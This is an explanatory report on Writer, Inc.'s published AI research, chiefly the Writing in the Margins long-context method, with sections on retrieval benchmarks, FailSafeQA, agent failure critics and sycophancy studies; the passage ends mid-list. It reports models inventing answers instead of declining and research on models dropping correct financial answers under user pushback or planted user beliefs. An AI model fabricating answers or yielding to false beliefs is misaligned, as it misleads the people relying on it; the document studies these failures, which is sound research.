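# Writer's published AI research: Writing in the Margins, its other papers and its disclosures about Palmyra

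## Writer's research record and how language models read long documents

Writer (Writer, Inc., or WRITER in its own marketing) is a San Francisco company that sells AI software to large businesses and builds its own language models. Chief executive May Habib and chief technology officer Waseem AlShikh founded it in 2020. They had run a machine-translation company called Qordoba since 2013. According to Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors, they rebuilt Qordoba as Writer after the arrival of the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. They thought the transformer could "translate" a company's off-brand text into its house style. VentureBeat, in *Writer releases Palmyra X5, delivers near GPT-4 performance at 75% lower cost*, put the company's valuation at $1.9 billion in April 2025 and named Accenture, Marriott, Uber and Vanguard among its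 customers.

Writer's main product is now Writer Agent, a platform that marketing and sales staff use to set up AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a job in steps and calls other software to carry them out. Palmyra is Writer's family of language models. The smallest has 128 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the family has since grown to include medical and financial models with about 70 billion parameters, a model for creative writing, and a line of general-purpose models whose names begin with X. Customers can also run Writer Agent on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

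Writer released its newest Palmyra model, X6, on 13 August 2026 as the successor to Palmyra X5 of April 2025. Writer built X6 by post-training GLM 5.2, which means it took a finished model and trained it further. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released the full GLM 5.2 model in June 2026 under the permissive MIT licence. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, gives the size of GLM 5.2 as 753 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active at a time. The Next Web pointed out in *Writer bets on cheaper AI agents with Palmyra X6* that post-training an existing model costs less than training a leading model from scratch.

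It is hard to tell how much Writer's own training added to Z.ai's GLM 5.2. Writer scored X6 at an average of 0.87 out of 1 on nine evaluations, against 0.86 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but it wrote the evaluations itself, and the four rivals in its announcement do not include plain GLM 5.2. The price comparison is also uncertain, because Writer lists Opus 4.8 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while SiliconANGLE's *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026) gives $3 and $15. Later, on 27 October, Writer (2026) announced invisible watermarks specific to each customer, which are a product feature rather than research.

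### What Writer has published and what outsiders can check

Writer's research page, *Advancing AI for the enterprise*, lists 18 items dated from April 2023 to July 2026. The page mixes papers with product launches. For example, the heading "Enterprise-optimized models" covers both the launch of Palmyra X5 and the paper on Writing in the Margins, Writer's note-taking method for long documents. Readers can test some of the items much more fully than others.

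Papers are the easiest place to start because they normally describe a method and a comparison in enough detail to criticize. *Writing in the Margins* (Russak, Jamil and colleagues, 2024) includes the prompts and names all seven models tested. Six are open models from Microsoft, Alibaba and Meta, so anyone with the hardware can repeat most of the experiment without Writer's help. The oldest item on the list, *Grammatical error correction* (April 2023), surveys research on software that corrects writing mistakes.

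The latest papers date from mid-2026. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a model a lasting memory of its user makes it more sycophantic, or readier to agree at the expense of a correct answer. *The Harness Effect* (2026) examines how the cost of running agents depends on the harness, the software around a model that decides which steps an agent takes and what text the model receives each time. It compares harnesses on the same tasks across six models, and Writer reports that its rebuilt harness cut the cost per task by 41% on average. Readers can follow the accounting, but the rebuilt harness is Writer's own commercial product, and The Next Web advised the usual caution about a vendor's figures on itself.

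Benchmarks and code allow a firmer check, because outsiders can run them on models that Writer did not build. OmniACT (February 2024) is a benchmark for autonomous agents that work with images as well as text. Another benchmark, FailSafeQA, followed in February 2025. Russak and colleagues released their implementation of Writing in the Margins on the code-sharing site GitHub. In June 2026, Writer was still adding datasets to its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

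A model card is a short data sheet that accompanies a model. Its value to an outsider depends mostly on whether the model is available. Writer offers several older Palmyra models for download, some under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and the 70-billion-parameter medical and financial ones under its own licence. Anyone can measure how these models behave, but it is harder to find out how they came to behave that way. NVIDIA's card for the financial model, *Palmyra-Fin-70B-32K*, lists the training data as a "proprietary internal finance dataset", and a Hugging Face discussion thread in June 2026 was titled "What is the base model of Palmyra-Fin-70B-32K?". For Palmyra X5, Writer answers set questions about data and training in a longer document, Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*.

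Of Writer's publications, its company posts give readers the least to test. Some summarise a technical report. Writer's *Palmyra Med* (2023) describes training models of 20 and 40 billion parameters on 200,000 medical examples, drawn partly from the question sets PubMedQA and MedQA, and reports that the larger model then scored 81.1% and 72.4% on those same two sets. The 2023 Palmyra Fin report, which Writer dates to the same day, is the finance counterpart. Other posts are launch announcements, which contain small uncorrected errors. Writer's *Product updates* says the 2024 version of Palmyra Fin scored 73% on the CFA Level II exam, a professional test for financial analysts, but the exam is Level III in a heading a few lines later. Contrary Research repeats the figure as Level III. Without the exam paper and the model's answers, nobody outside the company can tell how the model earned the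 score.

### Tokens, the context window and the KV cache

Much of this work, especially Writing in the Margins, concerns documents of tens of thousands of words, so understanding it requires some knowledge of how a language model processes long text.

A model handles text as tokens, each typically a word or part of a word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once, including both the text it receives and the text it produces. In 2024, Writer gave Palmyra X4 a window of 128,000 tokens, enough to hold a long novel. Writer's *Palmyra X5* lists a window of one million tokens for X5, but AWS's *Palmyra X5*, the model card for the version Amazon hosts, lists 128,000.

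A model answers in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt, which includes both the document and the question. During decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it.

Both phases rely on attention, the operation by which a transformer lets one token draw on others. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it compares that token's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token up to and including $i$, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values $v_j$:

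$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query or key. The model repeats this computation in each layer, and each layer runs several copies of it in parallel, called "heads".

The sum includes only the token itself and earlier tokens, because in this kind of model no token draws on what comes after it. The keys and values for a passage therefore stay the same whatever text follows, so the model can compute them once, during prefill, and store them in the key-value (KV) cache. During decoding, the model computes one new query, key and value per step and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole document again for every word of the answer.

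The cache can be reused for a second question about the same document if the document comes before the question in the prompt. If the question comes first, a new question changes the values for all the text after it, so the stored ones are useless. Writing in the Margins depends on this order because it makes many small requests about one partly read document.

### Reading in pieces

During prefill, plain attention compares every token in the prompt with every other, so a prompt of $L$ tokens produces a table of $L \times L$ scores. Doubling the prompt's length quadruples the size of the table, so the memory required is of order $L^2$, written $O(L^2)$.

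Chunked prefill avoids this by reading the prompt in pieces of $K$ tokens. The model processes the first piece and caches its keys and values. It then processes the second, whose tokens attend to everything in the cache and to the earlier tokens of their own piece, and so on until the prompt ends. At each step it needs scores only for the $K$ tokens in the current piece against at most $L$ tokens of text, so the memory needed for the table falls to order $LK$. Russak and colleagues note that the result is mathematically equivalent to reading the whole prompt at once. Many programs for running models support the technique, including the widely used vLLM.

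A document of 64,000 tokens, roughly 48,000 English words, can be split into 16 pieces of 4,000 tokens. If the model reads the document all at once, it needs a table of 64,000 × 64,000, or about 4.1 billion scores, for each head in each layer. At two bytes a score, each table takes up 8.2 gigabytes. If the model reads the document in pieces, the largest table, for the last piece, is 4,000 × 64,000, or 256 million scores, and takes up about half a gigabyte. The saving is 16-fold, the same as the number of pieces, because $L^2/LK = L/K$.

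Chunked prefill saves memory only on the score table. The KV cache must still hold keys and values for all 64,000 tokens by the end, and each token still attends to every token before it. Many current systems use attention routines that never write out the full table, so their memory use falls by less than a factor of 16. For Writer's method, the stopping points that chunked prefill creates matter more than the memory saving. After each piece, the model has a cache covering the document so far, and a program can prompt the model before continuing. Russak and colleagues used pieces of up to 4,096 tokens in most of their tests, close to the size in this example.

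### Lost in the middle

A language model may not use all of a document, even when the document fits in its context window. The best-known evidence is *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They gave models a question and a set of documents, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the answer was near the beginning or end of the set and lower when it was in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, was less accurate with the answer in the worst positions than with no documents at all.

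The finding led to a good deal of work on where to put things in a prompt. Russak and colleagues address the same weakness, which they call mid-sequence forgetting, by placing the model's notes at the end of the document, just before the question.

Models have improved since, and by 2025 their difficulty with long texts had less to do with information being in the middle and more to do with length. The simple test, finding one planted sentence in a long text, had become a poor way to tell good models apart, so researchers made it harder. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Ali Modarressi and colleagues planted sentences that shared almost no words with the question, so the model had to make a connection rather than match terms. GPT-4o answered 99.3% correctly on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its stated window. The database company Chroma tested 18 models in July 2025 and found that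 they grew less reliable as the input got longer, even when simply copying a string of repeated words.

Those results are old for this field. Neither test included GLM 5.2, which has a context window of a million tokens, five times that of the previous version, and the percentages are not a reliable guide to the models of late 2026. The results are still a reason to measure the size of a model's window separately from how well the model uses it.

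### Retrieval-augmented generation

The main alternative to giving a language model the full documents is to give it only selected parts, as in retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program cuts the documents into segments ahead of time and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question $q$ arrives, the program converts it in the same way and ranks each segment $s$ by its similarity to the question, often measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, $q \cdot s / (\lVert q \rVert \lVert s \rVert)$. The language model then receives the question and the top few segments. If those segments total 4,000 tokens out of 64,000, the model reads a sixteenth of the text.

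The model receives none of the text that the ranking leaves out. Relevant text can be missed because the document has been cut into segments. Suppose page 3 of a contract defines "the Supplier" as a particular company and page 210 caps the Supplier's liability. A search for that company's liability may return page 3 but miss page 210, because only page 3 contains the company's name. Information is also lost when text is turned into vectors. Russak and colleagues describe this step as lossy and expect the loss to be worse for longer segments, where one list of numbers has to represent more material. Contrary Research adds that when the search returns the wrong segments, even a strong model may make up an answer. Writer sells its own retrieval system, Knowledge Graph, which stores links between pieces of information to reduce such failures.

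Better ranking helps with the contract, but it helps much less with a question that depends on every document in a file, such as how many of its 200 invoices are overdue. If the system passes on only the ten closest matches, the model can't count any overdue invoices among the other 190.

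## Writing in the Margins: the method, the tests and the response

Chunked prefill already makes a program stop after each piece of a long document. In Writing in the Margins (WiM), Russak and colleagues use those stops to have the model write a note, called a margin, about what it has read so far. The model rereads the useful notes just before it answers. The method needs no further training, but it requires direct control of the KV cache, which customers who only send requests to a hosted model don't have.

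### The algorithm

The program cuts the document into segments and repeats four steps for each one:

1. It adds the segment to the KV cache.
2. It appends an instruction that asks the model to copy out whatever bears on the user's question.
3. The model writes a margin that opens with YES or NO. At NO the program stops the model and discards the note. After YES it lets the model finish and saves the text.
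4. The program deletes the instruction and the margin from the cache, then moves on to the next segment.

After the last segment, the cache holds the document but none of the margins. The program then adds the saved margins as ordinary text, followed by the question, and the model answers.

Step 4 works because no token depends on the tokens after it, so cutting text off the end of the cache leaves the rest valid. Cutting from the middle would invalidate everything after the cut. Umar Jamil, one of the paper's authors, explained in a recorded talk, *[Paper Club] Writing in the Margins*, that the program just changes its record of where the cache ends, without erasing anything, which takes almost no computation.

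One example in the talk is the question of whether a man called Ethan Washington is in a marble-floored room. Suppose a document of 16 segments puts Washington in the library in segment 3 and mentions the library's marble floor in segment 11. After segment 3, the model writes YES and copies out the sentence about Washington. It writes NO after each of segments 4 to 10. At segment 11, the cache holds everything from segment 1 onward, so the model can connect the floor with Washington, and it copies out the sentence about the floor. The final prompt places the two facts, which were about 32,000 tokens apart in the document, on neighbouring lines directly above the question.

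The order of the facts matters. If the floor came in segment 3 and Washington in segment 11, the model would probably write NO at segment 3, because little would yet show that the floor was relevant. At segment 11 the earlier text would still be in the cache, but the model would have to find the floor again without a note to help. If it missed the floor again, the sentence about it would still be in the document when the model answered.

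Another option is to sort the margins with a separate classifier. Russak and colleagues show how one model can classify the previous margin while it processes the next segment, in a single request. An attention mask, which controls which tokens can draw on which others, keeps the two tasks separate.

### What the extra work costs

Russak and colleagues describe the added computation as marginal. They report no running times in the paper or its appendix, so the claim rests on an argument about how many tokens the model processes. Jamil illustrated it with a book of one million tokens. If a program sends each chapter separately to collect notes, then sends the whole book again with the notes attached, the model processes about two million tokens. WiM keeps the cache, so the model processes the book only once.

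WiM does better than another note-taking method in that comparison, but it takes more computation and time than asking the question directly. For the same 64,000-token document in 16 segments, assume that each instruction takes 150 tokens and each margin 100. If every segment produces a note, the model processes 4,000 extra tokens along the way and rereads 1,600 at the end, about 9% more than the document alone. The notes add proportionally more time, because a model reads many tokens in parallel but writes them one at a time. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, writing 1,600 tokens of notes would delay the answer by 32 seconds. The overhead depends heavily on how much of the document is relevant. If only two segments produce a note, stopping at NO for the others cuts the delay to about four seconds.

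Jamil acknowledged that the notes "will slow down the entire request". He said that WiM is not worth using on text short enough to prefill in one go, and that it starts to make sense at around 64,000 tokens, the longest length that Russak and colleagues tested. Below that length, he thought existing methods of splitting a document work well enough.

Chunking saves memory but does not reduce the total work. A reader on the Hugging Face page for Russak and colleagues' paper added up the attention scores across all the pieces and got $(L^2 + LK)/2$, where $L$ is the document's length and $K$ is the length of each piece. This total still grows with the square of the document's length.

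### How Writer tested it

The tests covered the six open models and one of Writer's Palmyra models. Each model answered 100 examples per setting, with inputs of 13,000 to 64,000 tokens. Russak and colleagues used four datasets. Questions in HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG require facts from more than one place, while SQuAD questions require a single fact. In common words extraction (CWE), the model must find the most frequent words in a very long list.

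OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo judged whether the answers to the first three were correct. The score for CWE was F1, which combines the share of the correct words that the model found with the share of its words that were correct. A perfect F1 is 1.

"Writing in the Margins" compares WiM with two other methods on each model. In the long-context baseline, the model received the whole document and the question. In the RAG condition, the model classified segments one at a time as relevant or not, and only the relevant ones were passed on.

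This is an unusual form of RAG, because having a language model read every segment takes far more computation than comparing vectors. Jamil called the choice generous to RAG, since a 70-billion-parameter model should recognise a relevant passage better than a similarity score does. He expected WiM to beat ordinary RAG by more than it beat this version. That is plausible for single facts. For linked facts, the baseline shares a weakness with vector search: a segment that mentions the library's floor but not Washington looks irrelevant on its own. Russak and colleagues did not test an ordinary vector system, so the size of WiM's advantage over the RAG that companies use is unknown.

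### Testing the headline

The main result of Writing in the Margins is an average gain of 7.5 percentage points on HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG and of more than 30 points on CWE. A rise from 60% to 67.5% correct, for example, is a gain of 7.5 points, or 12.5% in relative terms.

The results table has an average labelled as excluding CWE, but it leaves out SQuAD as well. Putting SQuAD back shrinks the gains considerably.

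| Average gain from WiM, in percentage points | Over the long-context baseline | Over RAG |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG | about 7.5 | 9 |
| The same, with SQuAD included | 4.4 | 3.4 |

For the averages to fall that far, WiM must have scored about the same as the plain long-context baseline on SQuAD and several points below RAG. This makes sense because, when one passage contains the whole answer, a model that has found it gains nothing from the other 60,000 tokens. Writer's announcement, *Introducing Writing in the Margins* (2024), lists SQuAD among the tests but claims improvement only on multi-hop questions and aggregation.

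CWE results varied widely between models. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B rose from 0.36 to a perfect 1.00, while Microsoft's Phi-3-small fell from 0.77 to 0.69. Llama's gain alone accounts for about nine points of the 30-point average gain across seven models. Jamil told his audience that smaller models improve more, but these two models showed the opposite pattern. He also said that the method depends on how well a model summarises, which fits Phi-3-small's loss better.

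The most likely reason that copying out relevant text helps with counting words is that the most common words in the list are common in every part of it. Each margin can then list some candidates, and the model only has to merge 16 short lists for its final answer. If so, the gain should carry over to other tasks that can be split up in the same way, but less well to counting overdue invoices, where one missed segment makes the total wrong.

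With 100 examples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}$, or 5 points, so a difference of a few points for one model in one setting means little. The averages are more reliable because they cover seven models in seven accuracy settings, or 4,900 answers for each method. If all those answers were independent, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about one point. But the models answered the same questions, and if they always succeeded and failed together, the standard error would be about 2.7 points. A gain of 4.4 points is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

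A larger doubt is that some of WiM's gain may come from good phrasing in the prompts, which Russak and colleagues picked by hand. WiM has more wording to adjust than the baseline because it uses one instruction for writing notes and another for rereading them. Outsiders could measure this effect by running the comparison with several versions of every prompt.

The datasets also do not closely match the uses Writer advertised, which included analysing financial statements, summarising health records and recommending products. HotpotQA and SQuAD draw on Wikipedia, MultiHop-RAG draws on news articles, and CWE uses lists of words.

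### Removing parts of the method

Russak and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove part of a method to see what it contributes. In one, they kept every margin, relevant or not, to test the YES/NO filter. In the other, they gave the model the margins without the document. According to Jamil, the model did worse with either the margins or the document alone than with both. The document serves as a backup when the margins miss something.

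The averages in the ablation tables do not agree with the main results. Each of the 14 averages for the document alone and for full WiM, two per model, equals the sum of the model's seven accuracy scores divided by eight, so a true average of 0.70 appears as 0.61. The eighth column of the main table is CWE, so the most likely explanation is a spreadsheet formula that left out the CWE score but still counted it in the divisor.

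The error does not undermine the finding about the document, because full WiM scored higher than the margins alone even with its average understated. The result for the filter is less certain, because if the averages for unfiltered notes used the correct divisor, an apparent advantage of keeping every note could come from the error alone.

### Notes as an interface

Reading a very long document takes time, so Russak and colleagues propose showing users the margins, or notes, as they appear, to indicate progress. Users could mark each note as helpful or not, and the program would consider those marks when choosing which notes to keep. Users could also stop once they saw what they needed and avoid paying for the rest.

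Early exit suits a question such as the date a contract ends, although a later amendment may have changed that date. It is riskier for linked facts, because a reader who stops after segment 3 knows where Washington is but not about the floor. It fails for counts, which require reading every segment. When Jamil gave his talk in September 2024, Writer had a concept for this interface but no working demonstration.

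Writer went further in its announcement, describing the margins as "a window into an LLM's thinking", which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. The model receives the notes before it answers, so they can influence the answer. But it also has the entire document, so it may ignore a note or answer from a passage that no note mentions. The average benefit of the notes does not show whether the model used them for a particular answer.

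A direct test would alter one margin, for instance to say that Washington is in the kitchen, and check whether the answer changes. Russak and colleagues did not run this test. A margin may also be inaccurate, since the model generates it and may invent something. Margins can still help a careful reader verify an answer, whether or not they influenced it. The model is instructed to copy from the document, so a program can search for each margin's words and take the reader to the passage.

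### Reception and use

Kiran Kamble, another of the paper's authors, submitted it to Hugging Face on 28 August 2024, and it became the site's top paper of the day, a ranking that reflects readers' votes. Jamil gave his talk on 11 September at the paper club of Latent Space, a publication and community for AI engineers, according to Latent Space Notes' *Long Context Retrieval by Writer* (2024).

Jamil said there that the team would submit the paper to conferences. In May 2025 the computer-science bibliography dblp still listed it only as a preprint, and no peer-reviewed version seems to have followed.

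Developers have made modest use of the code. In April 2026, OpenTrain, a site that automatically compiles figures on research code, recorded 120 stars (user bookmarks) and 12 forks (copies for further work). Someone had updated the code as recently as March, but Writer had never issued a numbered release.

The idea reached more people through optillm, an open-source program that sits between an application and a language model and tries to improve the model's answers. Its developers based a plugin on WiM that gives models a short-term memory. Such a program usually cannot edit the model's KV cache, so the plugin presumably uses WiM's note-taking without its savings in computation. In *Unbounded context with memory*, the developer codelion reported that Google's Gemma2 scored 30.1% with the plugin on FRAMES, a question-answering benchmark, against 5.1% in Google's own paper. Google's test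 gave the model no retrieved documents, because they would not fit in Gemma2's window of 8,192 tokens, so much of the difference must come from having the documents at all. Nobody outside Writer appears to have repeated the original experiments.

Writer promised WiM on "select WRITER models later this fall" (autumn 2024). It does not appear to have announced a release since, although it could have built the technique into a product without naming it.

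### Later methods for the same problem

Researchers have kept working on the gap between what a model can read and what it uses. *ReContext* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents the method most similar to WiM, which also keeps the document in place and repeats evidence from it just before the question. Unlike WiM, it uses the model's attention to find that evidence. The model reads the document and the question, and the program checks which document tokens receive the most attention from the last few tokens of the prompt. It then copies the sentences containing those tokens into the prompt and repeats the process.

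The repetition helps when one fact leads to another. Once the sentence about Washington in the library is next to the question, the model can focus on the library's floor in the second reading. On three of the datasets, a second round raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.22. Across eight datasets of 128,000 tokens and three small open models, ReContext raised average accuracy from 0.24 to 0.30. The program copies its sentences, so it cannot invent them as a model writing a margin can. Zhao and colleagues neither cite WiM nor compare against it, so their result supports the general idea of repeating evidence but does not show which method does it better.

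Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, doubt that writing more text is the right remedy at all. Their argument concerns the attention weights. Suppose that $m$ irrelevant tokens score within $\Delta$ of the one token that matters. The weight $a$ on that token then cannot exceed

$$a \le \frac{1}{1 + m e^{-\Delta}}$$

As a document grows, $m$ increases and the weight shrinks towards zero. Text that the model generates afterwards is subject to the same dilution, so it cannot recover a fact that the model hardly attends to.

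This argument only partly applies to WiM, because WiM writes margins after each segment rather than at the end of the document. Suppose one token in 100 is a close competitor, with $\Delta = 2$. After a first segment of 4,000 tokens, $m$ is 40 and the limit on the weight is 0.16. After 64,000 tokens, $m$ is 640 and the limit is 0.011. A margin about an early fact is therefore easier to write than an answer that must find the fact in the full text, but this advantage disappears for a fact in the last segment. Bansal and colleagues allow that generated text can help if some of it first gives the fact a substantial weight, as a margin about an early fact may do.

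*Let's (not) just put things in Context* proposes its own remedy, test-time training, which adjusts the model itself to the document. The program fills the KV cache once, then trains the model for a few steps to predict short, randomly chosen passages. It changes only the parameters that produce the queries, so the cache stays valid. With Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, this raised scores by an average of 12.6 points across parts of LongBench-v2, a set of multiple-choice questions on long texts, and 14.1 points across parts of ZeroScrolls, another collection. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. It did not compare its method with WiM.

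A second team had less success with the method, called qTTT. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried it on a later version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering. They suspected the problem was training on random passages, since most of a long document is irrelevant to the question. In their own method, the model first marks up to eight passages that seem to support an answer, then trains on those.

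| Accuracy on LongBench-v2 (%), from Zhu and colleagues | Under 64,000 tokens | 64,000 to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Model without extra training | 46.7 | 30.7 |
| qTTT | 44.7 | 34.0 |
| Training on passages the model chose | 47.7 | 35.3 |

The marked passages resemble margins, although the program trains on them rather than putting them in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues did not test WiM, but their figures suggest that a model can pick out useful evidence for itself, and that doing so matters more as documents get longer. Under 64,000 tokens, where Writer tested WiM, the gain was one point.

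WiM never revises a margin, but some other methods do revise their notes. In *The Model Knows When to Stop* (2026), the model keeps one set of notes and rewrites it after every chunk, within a fixed length. It is instructed to maintain counts, chains of evidence and unresolved contradictions, which would suit the overdue invoices better than 16 separate notes. However, a fact the model drops from the notes may be lost. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes training a model to write and edit such a record before it answers. The researchers discarded any training example in which one piece of evidence was nearly enough by itself, so that the model would need this skill.

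## Writer's research on retrieval, agent failures and sycophancy

Three months before *Writing in the Margins*, Writer published a ranking of retrieval systems in which its own product came first. Most of its evaluation research since then has instead been about how models behave when the text they receive is damaged, missing, distracting or false.

### The retrieval ranking

*Comparative Analysis of Retrieval Systems in the Real World* (Mozolevskyi and AlShikh, 2024) compared eight RAG systems on RobustQA, a question-answering benchmark that covers eight areas such as biomedicine, finance and technology. Seven of the systems used products or open-source tools from other companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Pinecone. The eighth, Writer Retrieval, combined a language model with a graph search and scored highest, at 86.31. The runner-up, which paired LlamaIndex with Weaviate,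 scored 75.89, and Amazon's system came last with 32.74.

A ten-point lead is wide, but its cause is unclear. Microsoft's system used GPT-4 and Google's used Bison, but Mozolevskyi and AlShikh do not name the model behind Writer's system, so it could have won through better search, a better model or both. They give response times only as limits, such as under 0.6 seconds for Writer. They also describe RobustQA as a test of how systems handle reworded questions, although its title refers to adapting to different subject areas.

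### FailSafeQA

Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025), in *Expect the Unexpected*, tested what happens when users type carelessly or upload the wrong file. Their benchmark, FailSafeQA, has 220 questions about the annual reports that US companies file with regulators. Nearly all the reports are longer than 16,000 tokens.

Each question comes in several versions. One contains spelling mistakes, another is cut down to search terms, and a third avoids financial vocabulary, so that a question about the primary reason for a revenue increase becomes "Why did the company make more money in 2017?" A fourth keeps the question the same but garbles the report with simulated scanning errors. A good model should still answer all of these, but it should decline to answer when the report is missing or unrelated to the question.

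Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marks each response from 1 to 6, and 4 or more is a pass. Robustness, $R$, is the share of questions on which a model passes the original and all four altered versions. Palmyra-Fin, Writer's financial model, passed 89% to 96% of the questions in each version, but only 83% in all five. Context grounding, $G$, is the share of unanswerable cases in which a model properly declines. Kamble and colleagues combine the two into a compliance score:

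$$\text{compliance} = \frac{1.25\,RG}{0.25\,G + R}$$

This formula gives more weight to $G$, so a model that invents answers scores badly even if it copes well with poor spelling.

| Selected models on FailSafeQA | Robustness | Context grounding | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin-128k | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
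| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

OpenAI's o3-mini was the most robust model, but it made something up in 41% of the cases where it should have declined to answer. Kamble and colleagues see a trade-off between answering and declining, which they say needs more research. Their results only partly support this trade-off. The reasoning models, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, answered well and declined badly. But across all 24 models, the two scores have a weak positive correlation of about 0.4, because several small models did badly at both.

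Palmyra-Fin came first on Writer's benchmark by 0.01, but it ties with Qwen2.5-32B if $R$ and $G$ are weighted equally. With 220 questions, a robustness score of 0.83 has a standard error of about 0.025, so the test cannot distinguish the two models anyway. The choice of judge probably did not help Palmyra-Fin, since the judge belongs to the same model family as its closest rival.

Palmyra-Fin was best at spotting an irrelevant report, and properly declined in 95% of those cases. With no report at all, it declined in only 66%. It was also more likely to invent material when asked for a piece of writing, such as a blog post, than when asked a question. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

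### Why predicting failure may not prevent it

FailSafeQA evaluates single answers, but Writer has also studied agents, which take many steps to complete a task. In November 2025 it published *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, on judging agents by their results across different kinds of task. Its next agent paper, in February 2026, examined what happens when a second model interrupts an agent that seems to be failing partway through a job.

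In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, called a critic, to read each step an agent takes and estimate the chance that the run will fail. On tasks it had not seen, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that when it compared a step from a failed run with one from a successful run, it rated the failed run as riskier about 94% of the time. When the estimate rose above 60%, the program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

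On one set of 100 HotpotQA questions, an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B got 58 right by itself and 54 right with the critic switched on. With the critic, it solved 7 of the 42 questions it had failed but failed 11 of the 58 it had solved. In one of those 11, the agent had correctly answered 1974 at its first step, but after three interruptions it searched at length and settled on 2004.

Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, $r$ the share of those failures that the critic rescues, and $d$ the share of successes that it disrupts. The change in the success rate is

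$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

so intervening pays only when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.42, $r$ is 7/42 or about 0.17, and $d$ is 11/58 or about 0.19. The threshold is therefore 0.53, so this critic would be worth using only if the agent failed more than 53% of its tasks.

The full results follow the same pattern. On HotpotQA, where the agents usually succeeded without intervention, no form of intervention improved any of the three models tested. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to under 39% with every form. Many of its runs looped until they ran out of steps, and the share that ended with no answer rose from 3% to 46%. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores where the agents nearly always failed, Qwen-3-8B's success rate improved from 5.8% to 8.6%.

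The critic was less accurate in use than an AUROC of 0.94 suggests. In the example, it interrupted 78 of the 100 runs at least three times, although the agent alone would have failed only 42. AUROC measures whether a critic ranks risky steps above safe ones, and a critic can do that well while rating nearly every step as too risky. In another test on HotpotQA, the critic's timing was only slightly better than random. The agent got 57% right alone, 51% with the critic and 49% when interrupted equally often at random moments.

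A failure predictor may learn to recognise hard questions more than runs that are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this by comparing failed and successful runs of the same task. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, warns that a high AUROC can reflect the task's difficulty or the model's ability. It recommends judging an alarm by whether the resulting action fixes the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts.

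Equal attempts matter here because an agent may fail a question on one attempt and solve it on the next without help. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that taking the better of two attempts would raise Qwen-3-8B from 57% to 68% on HotpotQA. If a second attempt solves 11 questions in 100 that the first missed, it should also miss about 11 that the first solved. Repetition alone could therefore account for most of the rescues and losses in the example, but not for MiniMax's collapse.

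The condition for intervening is easy to calculate, but $r$ and $d$ are harder to estimate. Vasudev and colleagues advise running a trial on 50 to 100 tasks first. In their own trial on ALFWorld, the failure rate was 89%, above the threshold of 82%, which correctly predicted that intervening would help. But the agent succeeded on only about one task in nine, so there were few successes from which to estimate $d$.

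A perfect critic would have raised Qwen-3-8B to only 64.7%. Choosing the better of two finished attempts gives a higher score, though it also requires a perfect judge. Failure prediction can also save money by ending bad runs early. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* cites a method called FailFast–RestartSmart that cut token use by 14.6% to 20.4% this way.

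### False beliefs about financial questions

A critic's warning or a note about the user can lead an agent away from a correct answer. Writer announced two papers on this kind of sycophancy in June 2026.

In the first, *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered questions from two financial benchmarks. FinanceBench supplies the relevant company filings, while Finance Agent requires the model to find its own evidence with software tools. The researchers tried three ways of pushing a model off course:

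- **Rebuttal:** the user rejects the model's answer and asks it to try again.
- **Contradiction:** the user also proposes a wrong answer.
- **Personal preference:** a profile of the user contains a belief that conflicts with the correct answer. The profile appears either in the prompt or as the result of a tool call, as it might if the agent looked the user up.

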